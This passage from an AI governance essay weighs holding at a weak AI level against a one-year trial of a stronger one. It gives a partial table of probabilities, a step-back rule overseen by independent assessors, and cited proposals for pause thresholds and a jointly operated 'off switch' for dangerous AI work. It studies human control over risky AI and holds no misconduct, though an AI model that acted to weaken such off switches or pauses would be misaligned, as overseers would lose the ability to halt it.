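| Try the strong level for a year, then stay or move on | 92% | 73% | 82% |
| Try the strong level for a year, then stay or step back | 92% | 80% | 86% |

In this example, governments do better to stay at the weak level throughout unless developers can step back after trying the strong one. Even then, the trial isn't worth the risk if the chance of the higher hazard is above about 60 percent. The example also makes the trial look better than it would be, because a year's incidents would rarely show whether the hazard is the higher one, and the strong model may remain dangerous after developers switch it off.

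A government could write such a rule into an agreement before the hold begins. Developers would switch systems off or return to a weaker model if incidents and failed tests showed that the hazard was well above the expected rate. They would move on once independent assessors agreed that the transition risk had fallen to about h/(h + k), using the latest estimates of h and k. Otherwise they would stay at the current level, and the assessors would repeat the calculation every few months. The assessors would also have to estimate how long the agreement would probably last, because a government that expects it to fail next year should choose differently from one that expects it to last another decade.

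Bostrom stresses that tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing and able to act on the results. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) therefore recommends setting risk thresholds in advance at which development must stop, and letting technical staff as well as leaders call an emergency pause. Those measures would not be enough to stop everyone at once. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), MIRI calls for an "off switch", meaning the laws, institutions and chip monitoring that would let governments jointly halt dangerous AI work whenever they chose. Governments that only want to try a strong level would also need to have the off switch in place before the trial began.
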